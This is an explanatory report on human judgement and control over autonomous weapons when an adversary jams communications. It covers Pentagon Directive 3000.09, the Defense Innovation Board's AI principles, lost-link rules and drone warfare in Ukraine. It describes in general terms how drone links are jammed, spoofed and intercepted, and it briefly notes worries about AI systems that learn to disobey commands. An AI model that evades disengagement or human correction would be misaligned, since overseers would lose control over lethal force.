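# Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons in contested environments

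## Autonomous weapons, human control and contested environments

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once someone has activated it. Navies and armies have used some kinds since the 1980s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. The United States, Britain and NATO all promise human judgement, oversight or control over such weapons. That promise is hardest to keep in a contested environment, where an adversary can disrupt communications, navigation, sensing or movement.

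In a common case from the war in Ukraine, a pilot is steering a small explosive drone towards a truck, using the picture from its camera, when enemy jamming blocks the radio signal about a kilometre from the target. The pilot loses the picture, and nobody can steer the drone or call it off. Most drones that lose their link fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained that if the data link disappears in the last kilometre, some Ukrainian weapons can continue to the target and hit it, using onboard software that may hold a library of permitted targets.

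If the drone stops or returns when it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, it may strike the truck after an ambulance has pulled up beside it. The pilot would have seen the ambulance, but the software may not detect it. Engineers and commanders have to choose the drone's lost-link behaviour before launch, when they know least about conditions in the last kilometre.

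### Who selects the target

Countries have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, so much of the discussion relies on the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy document usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in without further help once a person has picked the target and fired. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides what to attack. The weapon itself can acquire, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which is onboard steering during the last part of the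 flight.

The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is an autonomous weapon system because no person chooses the particular radar it destroys. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, describes it as a munition that can hover over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar emissions, and attack their source without human supervision. A person chooses the area and the range of radio frequencies beforehand.

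An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can override while it operates. The supervisor can stop the weapon, but it does not need permission to fire. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Patriot air-defence system can work this way. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists them among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

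Artificial intelligence appears nowhere in these three definitions. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in *AI Principles* (2019) that the Harpy qualifies as an autonomous weapon under the directive without needing AI, as do Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American radar-hunting drones that the Pentagon cancelled in the 1980s. Conversely, a drone that uses a neural network to keep its aim on a truck is semi-autonomous if the pilot picked the truck. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

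The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can still be very fine, and the jammed drone could fall on either side of it. Under the Department of Defense definition, a "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. So if the pilot had marked one truck and the software steers to that truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous even after the link is lost. If the software instead searches for anything that fits its target profile (the sensor pattern or object category that it is set to attack) and attacks the best match, the weapon is autonomous. Horowitz's description would fit either drone. The two could share an airframe, a camera and most of their code, and an observer on the ground could not tell them apart. The Defense Innovation Board described a similar difficulty in 2019, when it wrote that the line between "selection"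 and "detection" was open for discussion.

Others dispute the definition itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn propose asking how much discretion a weapon has instead of whether it is autonomous. CSIS would widen the category to include the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, because it expects such software will soon be able to select and engage targets without a person. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, hold that today's targeting aids are not weapon systems, because people decide whether to act on their recommendations. The disagreement is therefore a narrow one about whether someone really makes a decision after the recommendation and before the launch, which can vary from one headquarters to the next.

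The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### The stages of an attack

It helps to break an attack into steps, because a person can act in a different way at each one and jamming affects some steps more than others.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
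|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up a possible target | Choose where to search and with what |
| Identify | Analysts or software work out what the object is | Compare it with other intelligence, ask for another look |
| Decide | A commander settles whether to attack | Approve, refuse, wait, attach conditions |
| Release | The weapon leaves its launcher | Hold fire; set limits on time, area and target profile |
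| Guide | The weapon steers to the target | Correct its course, if the link works |
| Abort | The attack stops early | Call it off, if the link works; otherwise rely on conditions set before launch |
| Assess | Someone checks what the weapon hit | Compare the result with the intention, decide whether to strike again |

"The operator" in accounts of drone warfare is usually several people. CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone to hit one target: a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. So the person who loses the picture when jamming starts may not be the one who decided to attack.

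In the Ukrainian case, jamming prevents the crew from guiding the drone or aborting the attack. It also makes the strike harder to assess, because the crew has lost its camera and must send another drone to look. If the crew had already found and identified the target and decided to attack, jamming does not undo those steps. Often, though, the crew has not completed them. A pilot may launch before looking for a target, and jamming early in the flight then leaves people with almost no role after release.

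The Harpy always works in that changed order. Operators release it first, and it finds and identifies its target afterwards, perhaps hours later. They approve a type of target in a given area, and nobody reviews that decision when the weapon detects a particular radar. A Phalanx gun completes the whole sequence so quickly that its crew mainly decides when to switch on the automatic mode and whether to interrupt it.

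Some of the most important choices come before any of these steps. The Council on Foreign Relations paper distinguishes between the decision to start a military operation, the targeting process that follows, and the use of a particular weapon. A commander may have spent days studying a building before anyone prepares a drone to attack it, or may have considered a target for only thirty seconds. We can't tell which happened from the category of weapon used.

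The Defense Innovation Board observed that the Pentagon already had systems without AI that it could not turn off or call back after a certain point. An artillery shell is one example, but the gunners choose where it will land. An autonomous weapon that can no longer be recalled may still have to choose its target, so much more depends on the limits people set before launch.

### The weapon, its effects and the environment

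Discussions of "control" conflate three things that a commander might want to control. The first is the weapon, meaning where it flies and whether it strikes. The second is the effects of the attack, meaning who and what it hits and how much damage it does nearby. The third is the surrounding environment, which includes the radio spectrum, the weather, the enemy's vehicles and decoys, and any civilians present.

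Control over a weapon in flight is neither necessary nor sufficient for control over its effects. A mortar crew cannot control a shell in flight, yet it can have good control over the effects if it aims well and knows that the field is empty. A drone pilot with a perfect link has complete control over the weapon but may steer it exactly where intended and hit a wooden decoy beside an occupied house, with hardly any control over the effects.

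The Department of Defense directive addresses both the weapon and its effects. It requires interfaces that let operators switch functions off, and it defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Under that definition, a drone under perfect control makes an unintended engagement if it hits the wrong truck, but a drone that loses its link does not if it destroys the intended truck and harms nobody else.

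Commanders can influence the environment but not fully control it. They can choose when and where to use a weapon, warn residents to leave, or attack the jammers first, but the adversary is also shaping the environment for opposite ends, and civilians move about for their own reasons. The Pentagon's list of what can make a weapon fail includes jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor or receiver), alongside coding errors and human mistakes. On this view, enemy interference is an ordinary cause of failure that should be planned for like a software fault.

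A standard that required full control of the environment would therefore rule out every weapon ever used in war. A more sensible question is how much the adversary's partial control of the environment reduces the commander's control over the weapon and its effects, which depends on what the adversary does. Jamming removes control of the weapon, but the effects may still be much as planned if the drone keeps to the truck the pilot picked and the road stays empty. A good decoy prevents the intended effects even though the pilot can still communicate with the drone and steer it.

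The Harpy shows how a weapon can behave predictably over a long flight and still have unpredictable effects. CEPA considers its behaviour predictable because a person has fixed the area and the frequencies, but still sees a risk of collateral damage. One reason for that risk is that the enemy chooses where to put its radars, and could move one from a field to a site next to a clinic during the Harpy's nine-hour flight.

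### Judgement and control

Human judgement is a person's informed decision to use force, which they may make before launch. Human control is the ability to determine, limit or stop what a weapon does. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy requires judgement, which means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require manual control of it.

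Suppose the pilot and the commander had watched the truck for ten minutes, recognised it as an ammunition carrier, seen that the road was clear and agreed to strike. The link then fails and the drone continues to the truck. The pilot and commander exercised judgement, but they could not steer or stop the weapon over the last kilometre. Whether their decision still holds when the drone arrives depends on how much the road can change in those seconds. This reasoning is much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours.

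The opposite case, control without judgement, is less familiar. An operator may have a flawless link and a working abort button, but see only a red marker labelled "hostile" on the screen. The operator can stop the weapon at any moment but has no basis for deciding whether to. The Defense Innovation Board compared a commander's responsibility with consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. This operator's decision is not informed. An adversary who can corrupt what the screen shows can undermine the operator's judgement without cutting the link.

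Governments have not agreed on one term for the human role, as a comparison by The Cove, an Australian Army website, shows. The American directive uses "judgement". A British defence rulebook of November 2024 uses "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In the international talks, "meaningful human control" has caused the most trouble. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes this to the word "meaningful", since nobody disputes that humans should control weapons. The choice between "judgement" and "control" also matters when communications can be jammed. If a drone loses its link while closing on the truck its crew chose, the attack could meet a requirement for judgement but would fail a requirement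 for control under which someone must be able to stop the drone throughout.

### The legal rules and the status of advice

The law of war applies whichever term a ministry uses, and three of its rules recur in arguments about these weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, meaning those practicable in the circumstances at the time. As the Defense Innovation Board noted, these duties bind commanders and operators, who cannot transfer them to a weapon.

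The Defense Innovation Board is a federal advisory committee that studies questions and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, who may accept, change or disregard them. The Board has no authority to give orders, so when it proposed five principles for military AI in October 2019, no officer or contractor was bound by the proposal. The principles became Pentagon policy only when the Secretary adopted a version of them by memorandum on 21 February 2020, with some of the wording changed.

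## What the Defense Innovation Board advised and what Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for advice in July 2018. Over about a year, the Board held two public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises with military staff. It then recommended that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" concerns unintended bias, which the Board thought might matter more outside combat than in it. "Traceable" means that technical experts can understand and audit the data, design and methods behind a system. "Responsible", "reliable" and "governable" are the most relevant to control of a weapon.

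All five principles apply only to AI. They don't cover autonomous weapons without AI, such as the radar-hunting drones of the 1980s, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

### Responsible: who answers for an attack

Under the Board's "responsible" principle, people would apply "appropriate levels of judgment" to military AI and answer for how the department builds, fields and uses it, as well as for the results. The Board described three layers of responsibility. The people who set a weapon's requirements, design it, buy it, test it and train its users are responsible for that work. During hostilities, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use the weapon, under the law of war, the rules of engagement and their superiors' intent. After the fighting, the military can discipline individuals, and the United States as a state bears responsibility under international law for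 wrongful acts by its forces.

If the jammed drone hits an ambulance, at least two of those layers are involved. An engineer chose the lost-link behaviour, perhaps years earlier, and a commander launched the drone towards a jammer. The Board warned that people often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late. It wanted contractors, programme managers and defence officials to establish from the outset who was responsible for each decision. It also noted that the US government indemnifies some defence suppliers against claims from injured third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks in development.

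Commanders and operators can be held responsible for an attack only if they know enough about it. The Board said they need information on how the system behaves, relevant training, intelligence and awareness of the situation. Its standard is based on the information available in the circumstances at the time, so commanders do not need perfect knowledge. A commander who launches towards a road that reconnaissance showed to be empty five minutes ago may well meet the standard. But that commander would not meet it, however good the reconnaissance, without knowing that the drone will look for another target if it loses its first.

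According to the Board, holding anyone accountable in war depends on a command-and-control system that makes clear which commander and which operator is responsible for what, and such a system needs "robust and reliable" communications. Jamming attacks those communications. But the Board was describing the network through which a commander plans and directs forces, which does not have to include a permanent link to every munition in flight. A commander can lose contact with a drone after launch and still be accountable for launching it. If jamming also cuts off reconnaissance feeds and contact with the crews, the commander loses the information needed for the next decision. The Board's discussion of responsibility contains no rule for that case.

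The Board did add that judgement requires real options, such as holding back, using less force or stepping away from an escalating exchange. Two automated systems fighting each other may move too quickly for anyone to work out an alternative. The Board suggested adapting the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges once prices reach a preset threshold. A military version might cap the type or amount of force that a system can use, or require a new authorisation for each further step. A cap inside the weapon keeps working when the communications link fails, but a weapon that needs a new authorisation has to wait until someone can send it. Waiting is safer for bystanders but gives the enemy a reason to keep jamming.

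### Reliable: a defined domain of use

The Board's fourth principle was that every AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", meaning the conditions, targets and tasks for which engineers designed and tested it. The department should test safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout the system's life.

For a drone that recognises vehicles, the domain might be military trucks on open roads, in daylight, without snow, seen from a certain range of heights. Test results are much stronger evidence of how the drone behaves within that domain than outside it. If the domain is written down, a commander can check before launch whether conditions fall within it. The Board wanted designers to record their assumptions about the operating environment, the sensors, the data and the algorithm so that testers and users could check them.

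The Board acknowledged that for systems that keep learning after deployment, even defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult", and the usual test methods are not enough. Testing every combination of several interacting AI systems may be impossible. The Board also said the assurance needed depends on the stakes, with little or none required where nobody's life or property is at risk and much more where lives depend on the system. An adversary has every reason to push a weapon out of its domain, which limits how much assurance any test can provide.

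### Governable: noticing trouble, then asking or halting

The "governable" principle is based on the expectation that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. The Board asked for systems that can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they behave in unintended ways. Designers should list the ways a system might fail, including through enemy manipulation, and build it so that people can isolate it or interrupt it safely.

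The Board also advised that a system should be able to detect when it has left its domain of use and then, depending on the case, either "reach back" to a human operator for guidance or halt. It considered this most important for high-risk uses of less mature technology, a description that fits a drone choosing targets by camera.

With a working link, the drone might report that the scene no longer matches anything in its training and let the pilot decide. If the link is jammed, the pilot can't reply, so the drone can only halt. Halting is complicated for an armed drone in flight because it has to fly home, land or crash somewhere. The drone also has to detect the problem first, which is harder with a good decoy than with a lost signal because the decoy looks like a normal target.

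The Board accepted that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time, approving each action as it happens. It cited the scale of interactions, time and cost as reasons. It did not cite jamming, which has the same effect. The Board wrote that people would still supervise and would remain the responsible agents.

The Board made a second concession in footnote 85, where it asked whether the Pentagon should design AI systems that it can disable completely. It declined to require this because some existing weapons cannot be recalled after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, it called worries about systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and gave both considerations as the reason for the principle's wording.

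The Board could instead have set its standard according to whether a weapon still has to choose its target after it can no longer be recalled. That rule would have applied equally to weapons with and without AI.

The principle's wording on disengagement is also narrow, because it covers only systems that show unintended behaviour. If the ambulance pulls up beside the truck while the drone is working as intended, and the crew wants to stop the attack, this part of the principle does not clearly require that they be able to. The part about detecting and avoiding unintended harm does cover the ambulance, but once the link is down, only the drone can do the detecting.

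### What changed when the Pentagon adopted the principles

The Secretary of Defense's February 2020 memorandum kept the five headings but changed the text under them. The Department of Defense later copied the adopted wording into Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons that use AI to comply with it.

| Principle | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Text adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should" exercise judgement and answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel will" exercise "judgment and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
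| Reliable | A "well-defined domain of use", with testing for safety, security and robustness | "Well-defined uses", with testing for safety, security and effectiveness |
| Governable | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "The ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended behavior" |

Neither version's wording on disengagement guarantees that a person can stop the weapon. The Board's wording already allowed designers to rely on either an automatic or a manual cut-off alone. The text adopted in 2020 doesn't specify who or what does the disengaging, so it sets about the same minimum, but it no longer draws attention to automated disengagement, which still works under jamming. A programme office could satisfy the 2020 text with an abort button that depends entirely on the radio link. The adopted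 text also omits the word "escalatory", which expressed the Board's particular worry about machines provoking one another.

The change from "domain of use" to "uses" could matter too. "Attacking military trucks" is a well-defined use, but it doesn't specify the weather, the light or the state of the radio spectrum. Dropping "outcomes" removes an explicit statement that people are responsible for what an AI system causes as well as for the decision to use it. However, "will" is firmer than "should", and commanders' duties under the law of war do not depend on either wording.

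### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, before the Board gave its advice, and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Pentagon revised the directive partly because technology had changed. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing role in a range of systems, though not in every autonomous weapon.

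The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A small drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target arguably counts as a hand-guided munition. If software takes over when the drone loses its signal, the drone is at least semi-autonomous and the directive applies.

The central clause of the Pentagon's policy requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls on the people who build and buy the weapons. A separate clause requires those who authorise, direct or operate them to take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The policy has no general requirement that a person be able to stop every weapon at every moment. Only operator-supervised weapons must,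 by definition, allow a person to intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs.

Pentagon policy requires verification that a weapon meets its specification and validation that it meets the military need under conditions as realistic as possible. Together with trials and training, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 text adds that these adversaries will be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a trial on a range with no jammer would not be enough. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and officials must watch for changes in its environment after it enters service.

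In the directive, minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not eliminating it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objected that the 2012 measures had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas the 2023 measures need only provide sufficient confidence. The new standard is weaker, but it is also more realistic, because no test programme could ensure that a weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts.

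The clause on time and place matters most when a communications link fails. A weapon must complete its attack within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Human Rights Watch welcomed the added limits on area and other conditions.

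The 2023 text also replaced the verb "seek" in this clause with "obtain". Under the 2012 text, a weapon that ran out of time had to terminate the attack or "seek" additional input before continuing. Read literally, that allowed a jammed weapon to send a request, receive no reply and continue the attack. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with no link has to stop because it cannot obtain an answer.

This duty arises only when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, so losing the link does not trigger it by itself. If the crew set limits of ten minutes and two square kilometres before launch, and the drone can still reach the truck within both, the clause lets it continue without contacting anyone. How much protection the clause gives therefore depends on how tight those limits are.

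### What became of the lost-communications rule

In 2012 the Department of Defense had an explicit rule for lost communications links. It required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, would not select and engage a target that an authorised operator had not already selected if communications degraded or failed.

The rule allowed the jammed drone to continue to the truck its pilot had picked, and only barred it from searching for a different one. It did not apply to autonomous weapons such as the Harpy or to missiles fired from crewed aircraft.

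The 2023 version no longer contains this rule and mentions jamming and degraded communications only as possible causes of failure. Part of the rule's effect remains, because a semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone programmed to hunt for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. The result was similar under the 2012 version, which made the rule one of the conditions for avoiding review. A weapon that broke the rule went to senior officials, who could still approve it.

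The 2023 text, however, dropped the specific instruction to engineers. Before then, they had to design for link failure, whatever they meant the weapon to do. Now the classification depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The drone's tracking software might lose the chosen truck behind a barn and then lock on to a similar truck on the other side. Because nobody intended the drone to have an autonomous mode, it may never have gone to senior review. The 2012 rule addressed that flaw directly, whereas the 2023 text covers it only under the general requirement that designers reduce failures to an acceptable level.

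It can also be hard to tell from the hardware how a weapon is intended to be used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. If so, the drones are semi-autonomous because of their design and operating procedure, and changing either could make them autonomous.

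### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon stays within its limits or stops, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testing covers possible enemy action.

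The officials approve a type of weapon, so their review belongs to the first of the Board's three layers of responsibility. They cannot know what will be on the road on a given day, but they can insist on a lost-link behaviour that suits the weapon's purpose, at a stage when engineers can still change it.

A later version of the weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not set a numerical threshold for these differences.

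Little is public about how the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

Four categories need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
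- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other crewless craft, again by firing only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The operator-supervised exemption has widened since 2012, when it covered the defence of manned bases and defence from aboard manned platforms. In those cases the supervisor was usually close to the weapon. The 2023 version adds networked defence, including weapons located away from the base they protect, and the defence of crewless craft. Supervision in these added cases may depend on a radio link. If an officer ashore supervises a gun on a crewless boat, jamming can cut off the supervision that justified the exemption. The general clauses on failure and on limits of time and area still apply to that gun, but the directive has no specific rule for what the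 gun must do if it loses contact with its supervisor.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. In 2023 the department clarified that any one of four senior officials may request the waiver. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the newer waiver clause does not. The legal review still appears to be mandatory, because a separate section of the directive requires the military departments to carry one out and the waiver does not cover that section. The waiver also does not cover the clause on human judgement, so a weapon fielded without the senior officials' approval would still have to be designed to allow for appropriate judgement.

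### Why the United States chose "appropriate"

The American delegation explained the word "appropriate" in 2016, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. It conceded that critics might find the word too vague. Its answer, which the Board quoted with approval, was that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. The right level depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it and can control it, how close civilians are, how much conditions may change during the operation, the kind of risk and the mission's aim. The delegation added that the standard had to be flexible because technology would keep changing.

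Those factors separate cases that a uniform rule would treat alike. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea may not need a human decision for each shot, because the targets are unmistakable and no civilians are nearby. A drone that searches a town for vehicles faces changing conditions and has civilians close by, which are both reasons for more human involvement. But the delegation attached no weights or thresholds to its list, so two officials could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions while both staying within policy.

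Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also criticised the 2023 text for deleting several references to "control", which in its view covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A Pentagon official replied that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy, because people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from judgement. The official said it was cleaner to focus on the continuing requirement for an appropriate level of judgement.

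The reply explains the deletion but does not address the complaint about vagueness. The directive partly specifies who decides whether a weapon's design allows appropriate judgement. For weapons that go to senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that it does. For exempt weapons, the decision is left to the service that develops them and to the ordinary acquisition process, and outsiders see little of either. The directive still uses the word "control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires the operator to keep control over the choice of targets.

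One deletion was also less harmful than Human Rights Watch feared. The 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which suggests an enemy taking over the weapon. The 2023 text refers in several places to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which is broader and, on a natural reading, includes jamming.

### Pentagon policy in December 2026

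The directive came under political pressure in 2026. The White House ordered an update on 5 June, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline at early September. After that date, clauses of the 2023 text are worth checking against the version in force.

The order sets a direction for the update but does not prescribe clauses. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor the system and correct it when necessary. The jammed drone may have met that definition at launch, but it does not over its last kilometre. The memorandum also defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. This goes further than the Board's principle, which covered testing within a domain of use. The memorandum makes commanders accountable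 for the use of AI but never mentions human judgement. It refers to human oversight only once, to criticise America's competitors for showing little regard for it.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Just Security called for tighter definitions. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks individually, and nobody can make that decision for them in flight if they have lost their links.

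Congress has also been working on rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that the Senate's draft defence bill contained detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but that final passage was uncertain. The House committee's version also required the Pentagon to update the directive but gave the department more discretion.

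The department has also had friction with suppliers. On 9 January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth instructed it to adopt a new policy on the terms that vendors must accept for the use of their AI models. In February, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and a legal dispute followed. The June memorandum then directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz interpreted this as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and noted that most observers saw it as a response to the Anthropic case.

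This dispute concerns the supplier's control over an AI system rather than the pilot's. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces rely on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's restrictions would otherwise be an outside check on how the Pentagon interprets "appropriate". Without them, the chain of command decides what the word means, which makes the directive's wording more important.

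The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces by having operators, engineers and suppliers work in fast cycles of adaptation. A memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authority if Congress does not provide it.

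The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", so it may both develop weapons and use them. Under the 2023 directive, developers must design and test a weapon properly, and combatant commanders must use it only in ways that match its design, testing and approval. If a weapon behaved wrongly after losing its communications link, a headquarters with both jobs could learn from the failure and correct it quickly. It would also have to decide, perhaps many times a year, whether a software update had changed a weapon enough to require another senior review.

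## What happens when an adversary cuts the link to the operator

A small drone usually has two radio links to its crew. The downlink brings the pilot the camera picture and status data such as position and battery level. The uplink takes the pilot's commands to the drone, including any order to abort. The two usually run on separate channels, so an enemy can block one without blocking the other. In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the commander of a drone battalion in Ukraine's Azov brigade, who uses the call sign Yas, said that Russian forces had learned to jam both.

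A pilot who loses only the video feed can no longer aim but can still send an abort command, so a cautious crew could call off every attack in which the video fails. Losing only the uplink is worse, because the pilot may see an ambulance pull up beside a targeted truck and be unable to intervene. If both links fail, the crew's control is limited to the decisions it made beforehand.

Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, ranks the outcomes of jamming from the jammer's side. The best outcome is that nothing gets through in either direction, and the next best is that traffic gets through in only one. Which direction still works matters a great deal for human control, because the crew can stop the attack only if the uplink works.

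### Jamming, spoofing, interception and attacks on relays

A jammer transmits enough noise on a receiver's frequency that the receiver can't pick out the wanted signal. It has to overpower the operator's signal at the drone to block commands, and the drone's signal at the crew's antenna to block video.

Spoofing of satellite navigation affects the satellite signals that a drone uses to find its position, while its link to the crew may keep working throughout. Jamming drowns out those signals, whereas spoofing replaces them with false ones, so that the drone calculates the wrong position. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone flies by the image from its forward camera, shown in goggles, as War on the Rocks describes, and can often manage without satellites. Weapons that fly to coordinates have more trouble, as does any safeguard that depends on position, such as an instruction to return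 home or to stay within an area.

Figures for GMLRS, an American guided rocket that nobody steers after launch, give some idea of the effect of jamming. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that the Ukrainian armed forces told researchers nearly 70% of these rockets hit successfully in 2022. The share fell to about 30% over the following two years and was often only about 8% in 2025. Russian air defences also improved over those years, so jamming can't account for the whole decline, though Militarnyi describes electronic warfare as a significant factor for these rockets in particular. One remedy is visual navigation. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reported in October that Russia has equipped its long-range Geran drones to compare the ground below with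 stored map images. This lets a drone work out its position again, but operators still can't call it off.

An enemy can intercept a drone's video without breaking the operator's link. A participant interviewed by Molloy for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, said that anyone with a portable receiver could once tune in to an analogue feed and see which target the drone was heading for. Digital links that change frequency have made this much harder. Interception leaves the crew in full control of the drone, but it may give the enemy time to move the target or use a jammer.

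An enemy can also attack the equipment and people at the other end of the link. Molloy lists ground control stations, relay nodes and satellite terminals among the priority targets in Ukraine. Destroying a relay that serves several drones cuts them all off at once, however well the drones themselves resist jamming. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI, Watling (2025) found that strikes on pilots had pushed them further back from the front, which shortened their effective reach. He reported that most kills by FPV drones in 2025 took place within three kilometres either side of the forward Ukrainian positions.

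### Delay and interruption

A link can also survive but be too slow or patchy to use. Watling notes that FPV pilots need connections with extremely low delay. One of Molloy's interviewees put the speed of a fibre-optic drone at about 60 km/h, or nearly 17 metres a second. At that speed, if the picture arrives half a second late, the drone is about eight metres ahead of where the pilot sees it, and the pilot's correction takes more time to reach it.

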